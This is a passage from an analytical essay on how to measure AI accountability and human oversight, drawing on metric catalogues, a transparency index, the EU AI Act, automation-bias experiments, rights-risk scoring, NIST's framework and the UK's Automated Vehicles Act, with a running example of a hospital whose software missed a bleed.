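An indicator scheme applies the same set of questions to every organisation. In *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 64 academic and other sources and derived eleven "process metrics" for accountability. The metrics cover roles, a governance committee, risk tolerance, training, staff competence, records of the data, model and system, auditing, incident reporting and backup components. Xia and colleagues say the metrics are mainly yes-or-no for now, so most of the catalogue is a set of qualitative conditions, despite its name.

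Suppose our hospital meets every condition except incident reporting, while a second hospital lacks only a backup for the software. Both meet ten of the eleven conditions, or 91%, but only the first leaves the family with nowhere to report what happened. None of the eleven metrics directly concerns what happens to an organisation that gives a poor account of its conduct, so a hospital could meet them all and still lack the part of accountability that Bovens considers essential.

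A better-known scheme, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the first edition, in 2023, scored ten companies on 100 indicators using public information. The companies could dispute their scores before publication. For the second edition, in 2024, 14 companies submitted reports on themselves, and some disclosed previously unpublished information.

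That is good evidence that public scores can change what companies do. The researchers act much like one of Bovens's forums, since they ask questions, pass judgement and can damage a company's reputation, but a company can decline to answer them. They also score transparency, which Bovens considers a precondition for accountability but not a substitute for it. If the hospital's software ran on a foundation model, the index could help the hospital choose a supplier that discloses its training data, but it would not help anyone work out who was responsible for the missed bleed.

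Interviews are more likely than either set of indicators to reveal that the night staff had three minutes per scan. Indicators are better for comparing many suppliers or following one over several years, because two audit teams might ask different interview questions. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, point out that choosing an auditing tool involves choosing between qualitative and quantitative metrics, and that this choice determines the audit's scope. A hospital that buys a questionnaire about documents may not notice that this choice leaves its night shift out of the audit.

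Taddeo and colleagues, writing about military AI, also warn that developers may pick whichever tool suits them. They want an independent ethics board, with members from both the institution and civil society, to interpret the principles first. Such a board could choose the audit method before anyone knows which would give the more favourable result.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put high-risk systems on the market, to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article's only numerical requirement is that at least two people separately confirm a match made by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas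 such as policing and border control.

Other articles explicitly require measurement. Under Article 9, providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. Neither article sets a value. The supplier of the hospital's software could promise that it will detect 95% of bleeds, but a regulator would still have to decide whether 95% is appropriate. The quantitative provisions depend on the same kind of judgement as Article 14, although the supplier must at least commit to a figure before testing.

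Article 9 also requires testing to ensure compliance with the part of the Act that contains Article 14, so one could argue that providers need a metric for oversight too. A counterargument is that Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, and a radiologist who is able to notice an error may still miss it.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

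When regulators apply Article 14, they will have to decide what role the overseer must play. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human who acts as a gate from one who acts as a switch. A gate has to contribute before the system can produce a decision, while a switch can change or stop a decision that would otherwise go ahead. A well-known scale of automation puts software that acts only with human approval at level 5, and software that gives a human limited time for a veto at level 6. If the radiologist has to leave the room, level 5 software waits for her, while level 6 software sends out the result unread when the time runs out.

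Requiring a person to approve each result is not enough, because they can approve everything without looking. Baum and Laux argue that oversight in the legal sense requires people to be prepared and able to intervene effectively. This is hardest to achieve with AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reports concerns that Article 14 may be fundamentally incompatible with systems designed to act independently. Baum and Laux see a partial solution in overseeing systems in advance. For example, nobody can veto a car's emergency braking in time, but a person can adjust how sensitive the brakes are, watch the results and adjust them again. It is uncertain whether this would satisfy Article 14.

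### Do overseers notice mistakes?

An assessor can check human oversight of an AI system with a checklist or an experiment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of possible checklist items: the overseer has had adequate training, knows that people tend to trust AI systems too much, and has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they spotted and corrected its errors.

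Langer and colleagues consider lists cheap but possibly ineffective, and experiments informative but expensive. An experiment requires specialist staff, its results may not carry over to another hospital, and it is unclear how often to repeat it. They suggest using an experiment where a list gives no clear result. A hospital could then avoid an experiment by answering every question on the list clearly, even if its radiologists overlook the software's mistakes.

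Experimental evidence shows that this can happen. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 82% of cases when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did so in 80% and 20% of cases. All of the radiologists were qualified and free to disagree with the suggestions, which is roughly what a list would record.

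The experiment does not show how many errors the same people would catch at work. Software that was wrong 30% of the time would soon lose its users' trust, and radiologists who rarely see an error may check less carefully. But they may check more carefully when a real patient is involved.

A hospital could run its own test, but small tests are imprecise. If radiologists catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be 36–81%. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to 53–67%.

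A law that set a minimum catch rate could also have perverse results. Gaube and colleagues define the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Suppose the hospital replaces its software with a much better version, and the radiologists, who now rarely see a mistake, become less attentive:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds the software misses in a year | 50 | 5 |
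| Share of these that radiologists catch | 60% | 20% |
| Bleeds that radiologists catch | 30 | 1 |
| Bleeds that nobody catches | 20 | 4 |

Patients are far safer with the new software, but oversight has become worse by both measures, since the radiologists catch a smaller share of the errors and prevent less harm. A regulator who required a catch rate of 50% would approve the hospital with 20 undetected bleeds and reject the one with four. It would make more sense to limit the remaining harm and to treat a low catch rate as a reason to find out what the radiologists are doing.

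Qualitative assessment is better suited to finding out whether people can oversee a system effectively. Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and whether they have the authority, skill and time to act. They turned these questions into a template and tried it in four fields. In hiring, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight and each might leave the work to the other.

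A court could use both kinds of evidence about the missed bleed. If the hospital knew that its night staff caught only 20% of errors and still gave them three minutes per scan, the family would have a strong argument against the hospital, though the catch rate in a test does not establish whether this radiologist was careless. Evidence about the hospital matters because an overseer can end up as the scapegoat for an organisation's failures, as Gaube and colleagues warn.

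### Can anyone score a risk to a right?

AI can also harm people without physically injuring them. For example, if a city uses software to choose which benefit claimants to investigate, this affects the claimants' privacy, their right to equal treatment and perhaps their dignity. The AI Act requires some organisations to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, but it doesn't require them to give that impact a score.

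*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) discusses whether risks to rights should be scored. With scores, regulators could set limits, certify systems and monitor them, even automatically, and developers could compare designs. But Orwat and colleagues raise eight objections, some of which apply only to combining several rights into a single score. To combine them, someone would have to decide how much privacy is worth how much equal treatment, although the two have no common unit and partly depend on each other.

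Other objections apply to measuring even one right. Common privacy metrics capture anonymity or secrecy, whereas German constitutional law also protects people's freedom to develop their personality without worrying about what others do with their data. Risks that nobody measures may get less attention, and people may come to equate privacy with what the metrics measure. The errors people try hardest to avoid also vary by field, since doctors usually focus on not missing a disease and criminal courts on not convicting the innocent. Because companies hold most of the data about harm, outsiders can't easily check a score.

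The most fundamental objection is that a scale makes violations look like a matter of degree. A state may restrict fundamental rights only under narrow conditions. Orwat and colleagues argue that accepting a risk to the rights of some percentage of people treats those people as having less moral worth.

This objection is much stronger against grading violations than against counting them. If the city's software sends investigators to 40 innocent families because of where the parents were born, a court can treat each case as a full violation of the family's rights and still want to know how many there were. Anyone who permits imperfect software also accepts some wrongful investigations, whether or not anyone counts them. Orwat and colleagues themselves criticise the AI Act for accepting such errors in its high-risk category.

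The objection to a combined score is harder to answer, partly because courts don't need such a score. To decide whether the city may restrict its claimants' privacy, judges ask whether the software serves a legitimate aim, whether a less intrusive method would work and whether the restriction is proportionate. They can answer these questions case by case. Individuals may also object that a score is based on data about other people. A Finnish tribunal found statistics about others an inadequate basis for judging one applicant's creditworthiness.

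Orwat and colleagues are also concerned about who makes these decisions. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own products, which involves a kind of weighing of rights that normally falls to legislatures and the highest courts. Replacing scores with words would not solve this problem. Orwat and colleagues want society to decide which rights nobody should quantify and how to measure the others.

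### Leaving the method open

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation can choose quantitative, qualitative or mixed methods, and should document the risks that it will not or cannot measure. This partly addresses the worry that organisations will overlook risks they do not measure. The hospital could report an error rate for its software, summarise interviews with its radiologists, and record that it has no measure of how patients feel about a machine reading their scans.

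The framework does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. Taddeo and colleagues add that NIST designed its model of the AI lifecycle for managing risk in any field, and they find it severely limited as a guide to interpreting ethical principles in a specific field.

### A careful and competent driver

Britain has to turn a familiar verbal standard into a test for machines. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the principles for approving self-driving vehicles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase comes from criminal law, where it is an offence to drive below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts have long applied this standard to particular incidents without calculating a crash rate.

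Officials have to judge a self-driving car before there has been an incident. They could look at how it drives in tests and ask, for instance, whether a careful driver would have slowed down for a child at the kerb. Or they could ask whether it crashes less often than careful drivers do. The answers may conflict, because a car might crash half as often as people do but occasionally drive into floodwater that any careful person would have avoided.

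The statistical comparison also lacks a baseline. Crash records include drunk and exhausted drivers, and nobody keeps separate figures for careful ones. About 1,600 people die on Great Britain's roads each year over roughly 330 billion vehicle miles, which is about five deaths per billion miles. A maker would need about 600 million miles without a death to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that its car beats that rate. Careful drivers presumably have a better record than average, so proving that a car matches them would take even more miles.

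The Act leaves the details to a statement of safety principles, and the government called for evidence on that statement in 2025. It also requires the government to monitor how approved vehicles perform on the road, so officials can later use crash statistics that did not exist when they first approved the vehicles.

The Act is much more definite about who is accountable for the car. Each approved vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Officials can demand information from this company, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the approval. The person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drove itself. In Bovens's terms, the Act specifies an actor, a forum and consequences without using a crash rate.
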